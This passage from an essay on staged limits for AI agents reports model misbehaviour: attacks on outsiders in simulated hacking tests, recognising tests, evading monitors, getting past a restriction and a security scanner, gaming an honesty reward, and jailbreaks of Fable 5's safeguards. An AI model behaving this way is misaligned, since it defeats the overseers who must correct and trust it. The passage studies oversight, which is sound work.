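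The researchers also asked the model directly about the same situations. With about four or more clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack was outside its task and would harm a real person. Five of the six other models in the main comparison also often attacked in situations where they said an attack would cause harm. A developer therefore can't use a model's answers about what would be acceptable as a substitute for a record of its behaviour.

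For a broader test, the researchers created 100 simulated hacking exercises and ran each two to five times per model. They counted how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise. They also classified the reasons for stopping in the models' written reasoning, though many transcripts contained a mix of reasons.

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for stopping |
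|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

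#### Testing the premises

GPT-5.5's result supports the objection about opportunity. If its 500 runs were independent, the rule of three would put its attack rate below 0.6% with 95% confidence. But the model mostly stopped because the attack seemed difficult, so that bound may not hold where attacking is easier. A higher limit could make attacking easier by giving the model more time or more attempts. Opus 5.5 has a clean record over fewer runs, but the reasons for not attacking in its transcripts depend less on the difficulty of the attack.

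Models differ greatly in how often they recognise a test. Mythos 5 mentioned in only 2% of runs that the researchers might be testing its alignment, but when they asked it afterwards, it identified that purpose in 45% of its answers. Counting unprompted remarks can therefore understate how many runs a model could recognise as a test. Newer Anthropic models recognised the purpose much more often, both in their reasoning and when asked.

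There is suggestive evidence that models behave better when they recognise a test. Anthropic's newer models attacked less and more often said they were being tested. From reading transcripts, Järviniemi and colleagues think Opus 5.5's awareness of being tested partly explains its good behaviour. But they did not vary awareness separately from the model, so they can't say how much of the improvement comes from better training. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the institute disagree about the explanation. Awareness and better training could both contribute, and the attack rates alone can't separate their effects.

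A model may also attack more readily if it believes the target is fake, so a test can overstate the danger as well as understate it. GPT-6 Astra attacked in 32% of runs, even though it stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated. Models sometimes mistake real use for a simulation too. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI finding that, during the company's internal use, a model showed signs of thinking it was in a simulation 0.76% of the time.

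The remaining premise, that conditions will look different after the increase, depends partly on the developer. If an agent is never shown how much time it has left, it may have no evidence that its limit has risen from one hour to two until it has run for more than an hour. New tools or an end to approval requests would be obvious immediately. A developer who relaxes one restriction at a time and leaves the monitoring in place therefore changes less of what the model can observe.

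#### What a small doubt does to the estimate

A particular model's record may still carry over, but even a modest doubt about that can account for most of the estimated risk. Strigini (2025) describes a safety case in which the estimated chance of an accident is one in ten million per mission. If there is a 10% chance that the argument is wrong and the true figure is one in 100, the overall risk is about one in 1,000.

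Suppose the company is 90% sure that its agent's record will carry over to a higher limit. It expects a failure rate of 0.1% if the record carries over and 5% if it doesn't. The overall expected rate is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 5%, or 0.59%. More clean runs at the old limit can reduce the 0.09% that comes from the first case, but they leave the 0.5% from the second almost unchanged.

*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) finds a similar ceiling for self-driving vehicles that move to a new setting. With 200 failure-free scenarios in the new setting, adding 1,000 from the old one raised confidence from 84.4% to about 89.9%. Adding more from the old setting had little further effect. Once a company reaches this point, it should focus on gathering evidence about the new conditions.

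### Evidence about the new conditions

More realistic tests are one source of evidence. OpenAI's existing tests had missed failures of its long-running model, and it recommends that tests match real use in both the kind of work and its length. Such tests deal with censoring, but a model may still recognise that it is being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of their main replay results because it so often recognised the simulation.

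A developer can measure part of this problem by counting only the runs in which the model doesn't mention being tested. If a model has 300 clean runs but mentions a test in 240 of them, the other 60 support a bound of 5% instead of 1%. Even the 5% bound may be too optimistic, since a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

Developers can also replay real deployments. OpenAI reran a small set of cases in which its model had misbehaved, this time with new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. Replays use real work, so a model should find them harder to recognise as tests than invented scenarios. But OpenAI notes that the model doesn't always repeat its earlier action, because of randomness and imperfect reconstruction. A harmless replay may therefore not mean that a safeguard worked. Developers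 also can't replay the eighth hour of a run if every run so far has stopped after one hour.

Small increases keep the new conditions close to the old ones and limit how much can go wrong before the next decision, but they take time. A company that raised its limit by 15% at a time, as in aviation, would need 15 steps to go from one hour to eight. If each step required 300 extended runs and the company did ten a week, this would take more than eight years, and the company would have replaced the model many times by then. Doubling the limit each time would take three steps and less than two years. Small steps also give no warning of a harm that needs a minimum time. If an attack takes two hours, a clean record at 110 minutes doesn't show whether the model would carry out the attack if it had enough time.

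Because the developer hosts the model, it can also reverse an increase in the limit, so it may need less evidence before making one. Suppose the developer restores the old limit as soon as it detects a serious failure, and it detects each failure with probability d. If the failures are spread out, it should expect 1/d of them before it restores the old limit, whatever the failure rate. With d = 0.5, that is two failures. If the developer can tolerate two, it can raise the limit on a fairly short record and learn from what happens.

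The calculation doesn't hold if many copies fail at once or if the company detects failures late. It also doesn't help when a single failure is unacceptable, as with the deletion of PocketOS's database and its backups. To bound the chance of such a failure at one in a million runs, a company would need three million runs without one under the new conditions. It would do better to remove the agent's permission to delete the backups before raising the limit.

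## Raising limits in stages, and lowering them again

A *stage* is a period of deployment with fixed limits and stated conditions for moving to looser or tighter ones. A company that writes these conditions down in advance can't decide later that whatever evidence it has is enough. The plan for a stage should state its limits, who is admitted, what the company monitors, the conditions for loosening or tightening the limits, when the stage expires, and what a new version of the model inherits.

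Suppose the company with the email agent has ten offices. Each receives 40 emails a day, including 12 simple billing questions. A serious mistake is a reply that promises a customer money the company doesn't owe. Each such mistake costs £20 on average. The agent never issues refunds itself. The numbers in this plan are invented, but the reasons for them are in the calculations below.

| | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
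|---|---|---|---|
| Limits | One copy, 150 tool calls a run, drafts only | One copy, 150 tool calls a run; a bucket of 5 replies, refilling at 12 an hour | Ten copies, 150 tool calls a run; a shared bucket of 10 replies, refilling at 60 an hour |
| Who is admitted | Customers of one office | Customers of the same office | Customers of one more office each week, up to ten |
| Monitoring | An employee reads every draft and sends it | An employee reads every reply within 30 minutes | An employee reads every fifth reply within 30 minutes |
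| Promotion | 300 drafts in a row with no serious mistake | 600 replies with no serious mistake, or 950 with one | None planned |
| Demotion | Withdraw the agent after three serious mistakes | Return to Stage 1 after two serious mistakes | Return to Stage 2 if the employee finds two serious mistakes in a week |
| Expiry | 10 weeks | 20 weeks | 26 weeks |
| New model version | Restarts the count | Returns to Stage 1 for a shorter trial | One copy tries the new version in Stage 1 while the others keep the old one |

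Moving from Stage 1 to Stage 2 changes only who sends the replies, so the drafts are good evidence about the replies as long as the agent writes them in the same way. At 12 drafts a day, it takes five working weeks to collect 300. If none of the 300 contains a serious mistake, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1% on the rate of serious mistakes, or an expected loss of at most about £2.40 a day in Stage 2.

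A misread policy could cost more, because it would affect many replies at once. In Stage 2, the agent can send at most 5 + 6 = 11 wrong replies in the 30 minutes before the employee notices. In Stage 3, if every reply is wrong, the employee receives one of the first five and may take 30 minutes to read it, during which the agents can send 40 more. The company should therefore allow Stage 3 only if it is willing to lose £900 in one morning. If only some replies are wrong, the employee may take longer to find one, and the loss could be larger.

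#### Choosing the promotion and demotion numbers

A company that insists on a perfect record will often hold back a good agent. If the agent makes a serious mistake in 0.1% of replies, it has only a 55% chance of sending 600 without one. The plan therefore lets an agent with one mistake continue to 950 replies, which raises the good agent's chance of promotion to 78%. The chance for a worse agent, with a rate of 0.5%, rises only from 5% to 8%. The extra 350 replies take about six weeks.

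In Stage 3, the employee reads about 120 of the 600 replies sent each week. If the true rate of serious mistakes is 0.1%, the employee will find two in the same week about once every three years, so bad luck will rarely trigger the demotion rule. If the rate rises to 2%, there is a 69% chance each week that the mistakes found will trigger the rule. The company can accept some false alarms because a needless return to Stage 2 wastes some time, while a late return could lead to hundreds of wrong promises.

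Two other triggers should apply at every stage. If the agent tries to get around a limit, the harness stops every copy of the agent. If an employee falls more than 30 minutes behind on the reading, the harness limits the agent to writing drafts until the employee catches up, because the calculations above assume that someone is reading. Any employee can stop the agent, but only the head of customer service can restart it. When a stage expires without a decision to renew it, the agent returns to the previous stage, or stops if it is in Stage 1.

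#### What a new version inherits

In this plan, a new version of the model starts with none of the old version's permissions to send. It can leave Stage 1 after 100 clean drafts instead of 300, but only if it has first answered 300 past emails without a serious mistake. This shortens the trial from five weeks to about two. A company that uses another developer's model may not be able to keep using the old version during the trial, since the developer can withdraw it.

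The rule is useful even when the developer reports that the new version is safer. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes another test, in which the models faced very hard hacking tasks and could attack the surrounding systems instead of solving them. Without its usual safeguards, Sol tried to attack those systems in 56% of tests and Astra in none. But in the simulated exercises by Järviniemi and colleagues, Astra attacked outsiders far more often than Sol. A company that gave Astra all of Sol's permissions based on OpenAI's tests would have missed this difference.

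The company also needs to test its monitoring again. OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its written reasoning, and could sometimes evade the company's monitors when researchers asked it to. A monitor that caught 90% of Sol's mistakes might catch a smaller share of Astra's, and Astra's record would then look better than it was.

OpenAI and Anthropic now check new models before their own staff use them more widely. OpenAI requires an alignment evaluation that can block internal use. Anthropic introduced a 24-hour review before broader internal use of Claude Mythos Preview as an agent, according to *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, a research organisation. The longest run in Anthropic's hacking incidents took about 34 hours, so a 24-hour review can't include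 a complete run of that length.

### Early limits on language models

OpenAI used parts of such a plan for GPT-3. When it opened its interface to outside developers in June 2020, it required them to join a waiting list, reviewed their apps before public launch, and set quotas on their use. It removed the waiting list in November 2021, crediting progress on safety that included models that followed instructions better and a free content filter. These improvements gave reason to expect less harm per user, but they did not show how much harm remained.

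Microsoft tightened and relaxed its limits much faster. It launched its chatbot Bing Chat as a preview in February 2023 with no cap on conversation length. Long conversations sometimes produced strange or rude replies, and within weeks Microsoft limited the number of turns (a question and its reply) per session and per day.

| Date in 2023 | Turns per session | Turns per day |
|---|---|---|
| 17 February | 5 | 50 |
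| About 22 February | 6 | 60 |
| 24 February | 6 | 100 |
| Early March | 8 | 100 |
| 8 March | 10 | 120 |
| Later in March | 15 | 150 |
| End of March | 20 | 200 |
| 1 June | 30 | 300 |

The later figures come from Digital Trends (2023), Neowin, Tech Newsday's *Microsoft increases Bing Chat’s session limit* (2023), and two Windows Central articles, *Bing Chat now supports 15 chats per session and 150 per day* and *Bing Chat increases turn limit to 30* (2023).

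Microsoft explained in *The new Bing & Edge* that it set the first cap because very long chats could confuse the model. Users had to start a new topic after five turns, which cleared the earlier conversation. This limit fits the explanation well because it kept each conversation short. The daily cap is harder to explain this way, because a user who starts a new topic every five turns never has a long conversation, however many turns they take in a day.

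Microsoft added that the vast majority of users found their answers within five turns, and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. These figures indicate that the cap would inconvenience few people, but they don't measure how often the model became confused after five or ten turns.

Microsoft first raised the limits mainly because of demand. Its *The new Bing and Edge* said that users wanted longer chats, and that usage data suggested six turns per chat and 60 a day would cover most people's normal use. On 8 March, the Microsoft executive Yusuf Mehdi gave a reason closer to safety, writing that steady progress with the "quality of experience" gave the company confidence to expand testing, but his short announcement included no figures.

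Microsoft did raise the session cap in small steps of between 20% and 50%, and six of them in 15 weeks brought the cap to six times its original level. Unlike a developer raising a limit for the first time, Microsoft had already seen unlimited conversations and knew roughly what went wrong in them. A strange reply in a preview is usually much less harmful than a deleted database, so the company could reasonably learn from mistakes as it went. It described the public preview as a way to find long and intricate chats that its internal testing would not typically produce.

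### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI had a similar experience in 2026 with a model that could act. It gave some of its staff access to the long-running model that had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, and monitored their use. The model then did things that the company's tests had not predicted.

The hour-long attempt to publish results happened during a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told the model to post its results only on Slack, a workplace messaging service, but the contest's instructions called for a submission on the code-sharing site GitHub. The model followed the contest's instructions and got past a restriction on outside access to do so. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen it, and withdrawing the model's access couldn't stop them from using the idea. Six later record-breaking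 entries cited the submission.

In another case, the model found that other systems had solved its problem and kept their solutions private. It tried to retrieve the solutions from the scoring system. When a security scanner blocked the attempt, the model got past the scanner and wrote in its comments to the user that this was the purpose. OpenAI concluded that checking one action at a time was not enough, because a series of steps that each looked acceptable could lead to something nobody would have approved.

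OpenAI paused internal access and made four changes. It turned the observed failures into new tests that gave the model similar opportunities to misbehave over long runs. It trained the model to take fewer unwanted actions without permission, partly by helping it remember instructions better. It built a monitor that reviews the whole trajectory for signs that the model is getting around a restriction, and can pause the session and alert the user. It also made long sessions easier for users to inspect. The company reports that the model behaved more safely in actual use after its results on the new tests improved.

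OpenAI replayed past cases before restoring access, and judged that whatever the new safeguards missed was of low severity. That judgment is debatable for one of its examples, in which some of the model's processes had become stuck and it issued a command that would have stopped every process it had permission to stop. The command timed out and did nothing. When deciding on future limits, the company should grade such an action by what it could have done, because a similar command may not time out.

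OpenAI then restored limited access under continued monitoring. It reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks after that, and it has been adjusting the safeguards so that they interrupt legitimate work less.

This is one of the most complete public accounts of a developer tightening and relaxing an agent's access, but it contains almost no numbers. OpenAI doesn't report how many people used the model, how many runs or hours it observed, how often the model misbehaved before and after the changes, or how often the monitor raised false alarms. It also doesn't report how long the pause lasted or what result would have extended it. "Several weeks" without a serious failure could cover 300 runs, which would support an upper bound of 1% on the rate of serious failures per run, or 30,000 runs, which would support 0.01%.

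The new monitoring also didn't cover all of OpenAI's use of its models. OpenAI published its account on 20 July, the same day it linked its agents to the attack on Hugging Face. It had not been running its monitors of models' reasoning on the tests involved. OpenAI later estimated that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. The plan for each stage should therefore list every setting in which the model runs, including tests.

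### When users relax the limits

Users can also give an agent more freedom without any decision by the developer. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examined how people used Claude Code. In this study, a turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it finishes, it asks a question, or the user interrupts it.

The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in 1,000 exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while people with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions.

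Anthropic interprets the gradual rise in automatic approval as growing trust. Its employees' experience gives this some support. From August to December 2025, Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, and their average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. However, Anthropic released new models during this period, so the employees may have been responding to better models rather than to longer experience with the same one.

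Habit could produce the same rise. Claude Code required manual approval by default, and someone who approves nearly every request may eventually turn the requests off to avoid the clicking. The increase in interruptions suggests that experienced users hadn't simply stopped paying attention. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%). But experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more correction. And once users stop approving each action, interrupting is the main way left to object, so a rise in interruptions doesn't mean that they catch as many mistakes as before.

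Selection is the hardest explanation to rule out, because the people who reach 750 sessions aren't typical of those who start. The study's figures on approval cover users who joined after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged at least five a day. Suppose a quarter of new users are enthusiasts who approve everything automatically in 50% of their sessions, and the rest do so in 10%, which makes the overall average 20%. If enthusiasts make up three-quarters of those who reach 750 sessions, that group's average is 40%, even though nobody has changed their behaviour.

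The same effect may have influenced the figures for the longest turns, which declined somewhat after mid-January while the number of users doubled. Anthropic suggests that the larger and more varied group of users was one cause. All three explanations are probably partly right, and this study can't separate them. Anthropic could learn more by following the same users over time and comparing how each one's approvals changed after successes and failures.

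A later Anthropic study covered about 400,000 sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. That is an average of 1.7 sessions per person, too few to follow most people as they gain experience. Since then, Anthropic has made auto mode the default for interactive sessions, so a session without manual approval no longer means that the user chose to relax a limit.

Anthropic concluded from its February study that models could handle more autonomy than people gave them. It cited METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of nearly five hours of human work, but warned that this isn't directly comparable with the length of a turn. Even a fair comparison would show only what the model can complete. A developer who wants to raise a limit also needs to know what went wrong in the longest turns, which the study doesn't report.

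### The release of Claude Mythos

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and at first offered it only to a limited set of partners, for defensive cybersecurity. It decided against a general release because the model was so much more capable than earlier ones. About 50 organisations joined the programme, called Project Glasswing, to look for weaknesses in important software.

On 2 June, Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, each of which first had to meet its security requirements. By then, the original partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic also wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it had not yet developed safeguards strong enough for a general release, and that it knew of no other developer that had.

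A week later, Anthropic released such a model, Claude Fable 5, to the public. It has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, the successor to the preview, but its safeguards pass risky requests to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), the company deliberately made the safeguards strict at launch and expected to block fewer harmless requests over time. It released Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to a small group of approved organisations.

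The evidence for the public release came mainly from attempts to defeat the safeguards. Anthropic reported in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that its own staff, the US government, UK AISI and private organisations had spent thousands of hours on these attempts without finding a universal *jailbreak*, a technique that gets past the safeguards for a wide range of harmful requests. This was more relevant than the partners' good record, because approved organisations that want to protect their own software provide little evidence about what a criminal would do with the same model. But none of these announcements identifies the result that changed Anthropic's assessment between 2 and 9 June.

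The public release lasted three days. On 12 June, the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, and Anthropic suspended both models for everyone because it couldn't check users' nationality quickly enough. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used it to identify several software flaws. Anthropic found that weaker public models could identify the same flaws, and argued that the researchers' finding was too minor to justify a recall.

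Some American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 after the government gave its approval on 26 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. According to Fortune (2026), the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that the government had spent the two weeks making sure the model had "alignment" with American interests. Anthropic's more specific reason was that it had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, though the classifier also blocked harmless programming requests more often.

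That figure is clear evidence about one technique but little evidence about others. An attacker can also try more than once. If the classifier blocked 99% of attempts and each attempt were independent, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Anthropic added that even if an attacker got through, the model might not give enough detail to help them.

The two sides had not agreed in advance how serious a jailbreak had to be to justify reducing access. After the suspension, Anthropic began drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It scores a jailbreak by how much capability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use, and how easily others could find it. With agreed thresholds, such a scale could provide the triggers for reducing access that the June release lacked.

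In November 2026, Anthropic still offered two levels of access. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes a model for approved security teams and life scientists, while the public can use the same underlying model, with more safeguards, as Claude Fable 5.2. This lets Anthropic raise limits for one group without raising them for everyone. OpenAI also gave Astra to a limited set of organisations first, but planned to open it to paying customers "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). A stage that short could reveal common faults but would be unlikely to reveal rare ones.

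### The pauses of 2026

Both companies also restricted their own research in the summer of 2026, pausing some testing and some *reinforcement learning*, a kind of training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for good results. The table summarises OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), its later update in *Path to Astra*, and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

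| Paused activity | Condition for resuming | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's research runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access | A separate check of each kind of work against new security controls | Some resumed, but many were still paused on 18 August |
| OpenAI's reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Stronger isolation and wider monitoring | Resumed after two weeks |
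| A large OpenAI training run for future versions of Astra | New safety and security requirements | Restarted on 28 August |
| Anthropic's internal hacking tests | A live monitor, a review of recent transcripts and stronger isolation | Resumed after a brief pause |
| Hacking tests by Anthropic's outside partners | Agreement to a set of safety practices | Resumed by 31 August |
| Anthropic's riskier training environments | A similar live monitor, and for some a manual review | Most training resumed after several weeks |

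OpenAI had written one of its triggers in advance. Its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, defines a "Critical" level of hacking ability. Forlini's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes that the policy committed the company to pausing development if a model reached that level. On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out this level for Astra. Without waiting for the model to cause harm, it paused the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls, as OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes.

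Most of the conditions for resuming required the company to install a safeguard, which is fairly easy to check because a monitor is either running or not. But a company can meet such a condition without learning whether the safeguard works. Anthropic went further with its internal tests by searching recent transcripts for escapes from its isolated test environments. It found none that had reached forbidden outside resources, but it did find faulty settings that models had exploited. It also has models try to break out of the environments so it can fix the weaknesses they find.

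OpenAI had intended to gather more evidence of alignment from smaller training runs before starting its largest one. When it restarted the large run, it said the new safety and security requirements were in place. It also published test results showing that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempts to get forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for Sol. These results are for an existing model, not the future one the large run was meant to produce. OpenAI also didn't state how many tests Astra completed without attacking the surrounding systems, so readers can't use the rule of three to put an upper bound on its attack rate.

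When OpenAI first announced the measures, Forlini wrote that it was difficult to say whether they were adequate, because the company had not yet published a full account of the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI published that account on 26 August, two days before the large run restarted. After the incident, OpenAI also set clearer rules about who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

OpenAI estimates that monitoring, one of the new safeguards, adds about 20% to the computing needed for the work it monitors. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* notes that neither company halted its research altogether.

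#### Anthropic's earlier freeze

Anthropic had already tried a stricter procedure in April, when it stopped all changes to its training environments for about a month. It had been creating environments faster than it could check them, and some rewarded models for cheating. Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems such as broken tasks or rewards that a model could earn by cheating. Every environment that needed repair had to pass a new review before the company could use it again.

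This procedure has a clear condition for resuming and applies to each environment separately, so one faulty environment doesn't delay the rest. But it still depended on the people who applied it, and Anthropic later found that reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which left faulty environments in use too long. The company is now making it harder to dismiss a warning. The email agent's plan has the same weakness, because an employee can keep a wrong promise from counting against the agent by deciding that it isn't "serious". A second employee could check a sample of those decisions.

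Anthropic also reversed part of a model's training. In February, it noticed that Mythos Preview was writing notes to an imaginary reviewer and adding excessive disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty. It went back to a version from three days earlier, changed the training environments and resumed training. A developer that does this during training loses only computing time. After release, it can restore the old version but can't undo what the new one has done.

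### Which increases rested on evidence

These cases differ in how closely the published evidence matches the thing the company relaxed.

| Increase | Most relevant evidence published | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat, from 5 to 30 turns | Demand for longer chats and a general reference to better quality | How often longer chats went wrong |
| OpenAI's long-running model, access restored | Replays of past failures and several weeks of use | The number of cases and runs |
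| Claude Code, more automatic approval | Fewer interventions and more successes among Anthropic's staff | Harm in long or unapproved turns |
| Fable 5, public release | Thousands of hours of attempts to defeat its safeguards | The result required for release |
| Fable 5, return after suspension | Over 99% of attempts with one technique blocked | Performance against new techniques |
| OpenAI's large training run, restarted | New safeguards and tests of Astra | Evidence about the model in training |

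The public release and later return of Fable 5 had the most direct support, because the tests covered the safeguards that were supposed to make wider access safe. OpenAI's replays also addressed the failures that had caused its pause, but without numbers, nobody outside the company can tell how strong that evidence was. The first increase in Bing Chat's limits was based mainly on demand. The case for more automatic approval in Claude Code is based on users' choices, which may have little to do with safety.

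None of these sources gives a numerical threshold, set before the decision, that would have prevented the increase. The email agent's plan does, since a second serious mistake in Stage 2 returns the agent to writing drafts. A developer need not publish thresholds that could help an attacker, but it can still record them with a date and show them to an outside reviewer, who can check whether the developer changed them after seeing the results.

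## Who sets the limits, and under what pressures

A written threshold restrains nobody if the people who set it can change it whenever they like. Four parties can limit the email agent. The model's developer can cap requests to its servers, and the company that deploys the agent can cap steps and refunds. The employee who uses it can insist on approving each reply. The state can forbid a use or restrict the model's release.

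If each party enforces its own limit, the tightest one applies. Suppose the developer allows eight-hour runs, the company allows one hour, and the employee stops every run after two. The agent works for at most one hour. Raising the developer's limit to 24 hours would have no effect, but the company could double the maximum run to two hours by dropping its own limit. Pressure for longer runs therefore falls on whoever has the tightest limit.

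| Party | What it can limit | What it gains from looser limits | What it risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Requests, tokens and who has access | More sales | Lawsuits and lost trust |
| Company | Tools, steps and approvals | Less staff time per task | Repairs and compensation |
| User | Actions without approval | Fewer interruptions | Often little of their own money |
| State | Permitted uses and releases | Economic and military advantage | Harm to the public |

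### When a looser limit sells better

Suppose a looser limit would let the company use its agent for 100 more hours a month. The developer would make £200 in profit, and the company would save £2,000 in staff time after paying the developer. In each extra hour, the agent has a one in 1,000 chance of leaking customer data, which would cause £50,000 of harm. The expected harm is £5,000 a month, but the company would pay only £1,500 of it in compensation, and its customers would bear the other £3,500.

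The developer gains £200 and the company gains £500, so both prefer the looser limit, even though the total harm exceeds the total benefit by £2,800. If the company had to compensate its customers in full, it would lose £3,000 a month under the looser limit, so it would keep the old one. Competition adds to the pressure, because a developer that refuses to loosen the limit may lose the whole contract to a rival.

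Customers can pay to raise some limits. When Claude Fable 5 returned in July 2026, Anthropic let subscribers on several plans spend up to half of their weekly usage allowance on it for the first week. After that, they needed usage credits. Such an allowance is a reasonable way to ration computing power, but a developer that relied on it to prevent harm would have the least protection against the customers who paid most.

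Strict limits can also help a developer sell a model. Fable 5's strict safeguards allowed Anthropic to offer the model's other abilities widely. Once the model was on sale, Anthropic faced pressure to loosen them. In *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, Goldman (2026) quotes Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had just joined Anthropic, calling the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch". Users notice when a safeguard blocks a harmless request, but the victim of an attack may never learn which model the attacker used. A developer that adjusts its limits in response to complaints will therefore tend to loosen them.

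Investors can push a developer to loosen its limits or to tighten them. Anthropic released Fable 5 just over a week after it confidentially filed to sell shares to the public, and a popular new model helps such a sale. But Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that the US government's order against the model, three days after the release, could have made investors more wary.

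### The objection that developers hold too much power

A developer that controls who can use a model, and how much, may act in its own commercial interest and be accountable to nobody. Shevlane calls this an obvious criticism of structured access and replies that a society can put these decisions under public rules. Governments could set standards for which capabilities developers offer and to whom, much as they ban shops from selling alcohol to children. Independent civil society bodies could set the standards instead, or one organisation could host many developers' models and apply the same access rules to all of them.

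Shevlane's other reply uses the legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld's distinction between the freedom to do something and power over what others may do. If a developer publishes the model, which is the usual alternative, anyone who downloads it can use it as they like but gains no say in how others use it. A thousand companies could each choose a sensible limit for their own email agents, but none could stop someone else from sending a million fraudulent messages. Shevlane also doubts that wide access makes power more equal, since people with authority, data and money can often do more with a technology. For example, an employee can't ask to use a workplace surveillance system to monitor the boss.

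The point about standards is sound, but the freedom matters more than it suggests, because someone with their own copy of a model can keep using it when a developer or a government changes its mind. The reply about public rules describes what a society could do, and two events in one week of June 2026 tested how close actual practice had come to that.

#### The hidden restriction on Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June with a 319-page system card, a document about the model's safety. According to Goldman, Anthropic disclosed in one paragraph of the card that the model would deliberately give weaker help with cutting-edge AI development, such as building the systems used to train large models. Users received a notice when Fable 5 passed a request about cybersecurity or biology to a weaker model, but the restriction on AI development was "not visible to the user".

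Anthropic estimated that the policy would affect about 0.03% of traffic. The burden could still fall heavily on a few people, because most users never ask about training large models, while a research group might do so all day. Jeremy Howard, who leads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic was still using its best model for its own frontier research while hindering everyone else's. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, wrote that the policy strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopoly.

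The day after the release, Anthropic apologised and said it would make the restriction visible. The protest changed only whether users would know about the restriction, and Anthropic still decided which research its model would help with. The critics could object only because the company had disclosed the policy, and no public rule mentioned in Goldman's account gave them a right to challenge it.

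Hidden restrictions also make the evidence others need to set their own limits less reliable. A company that tests an agent on runs of different lengths can't tell whether the agent failed because the task was too hard or because the developer had weakened its answers. The developer has a reason for secrecy, since a visible refusal helps an attacker find out what triggers it. But the developer can keep the exact trigger secret and still tell users when a restriction has affected their work.

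#### The order of 12 June

Two days after Anthropic's apology, the US government ordered the company to bar foreign nationals, including its own non-citizen employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Kahn reports that the order came in a letter at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon and that, according to Anthropic, the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Officials told the company separately that they had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards.

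The government didn't publish the order, so outsiders had to guess at its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely basis. That law lets the Commerce Department tell a company privately, by letter, that it needs a licence for activities that may involve weapons of mass destruction. The department often sends such letters about selling chip technology to particular customers in China, but Just Security calls the breadth of this order "unprecedented".

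Anthropic accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". AI Village's *On Fable and Export Controls* similarly accepted that states may regulate their companies, but asked for a more transparent process. Others blamed Anthropic, including the security researcher Peter Girnus, who argued that a company that calls its product a weapon in every press release should expect a government to believe it.

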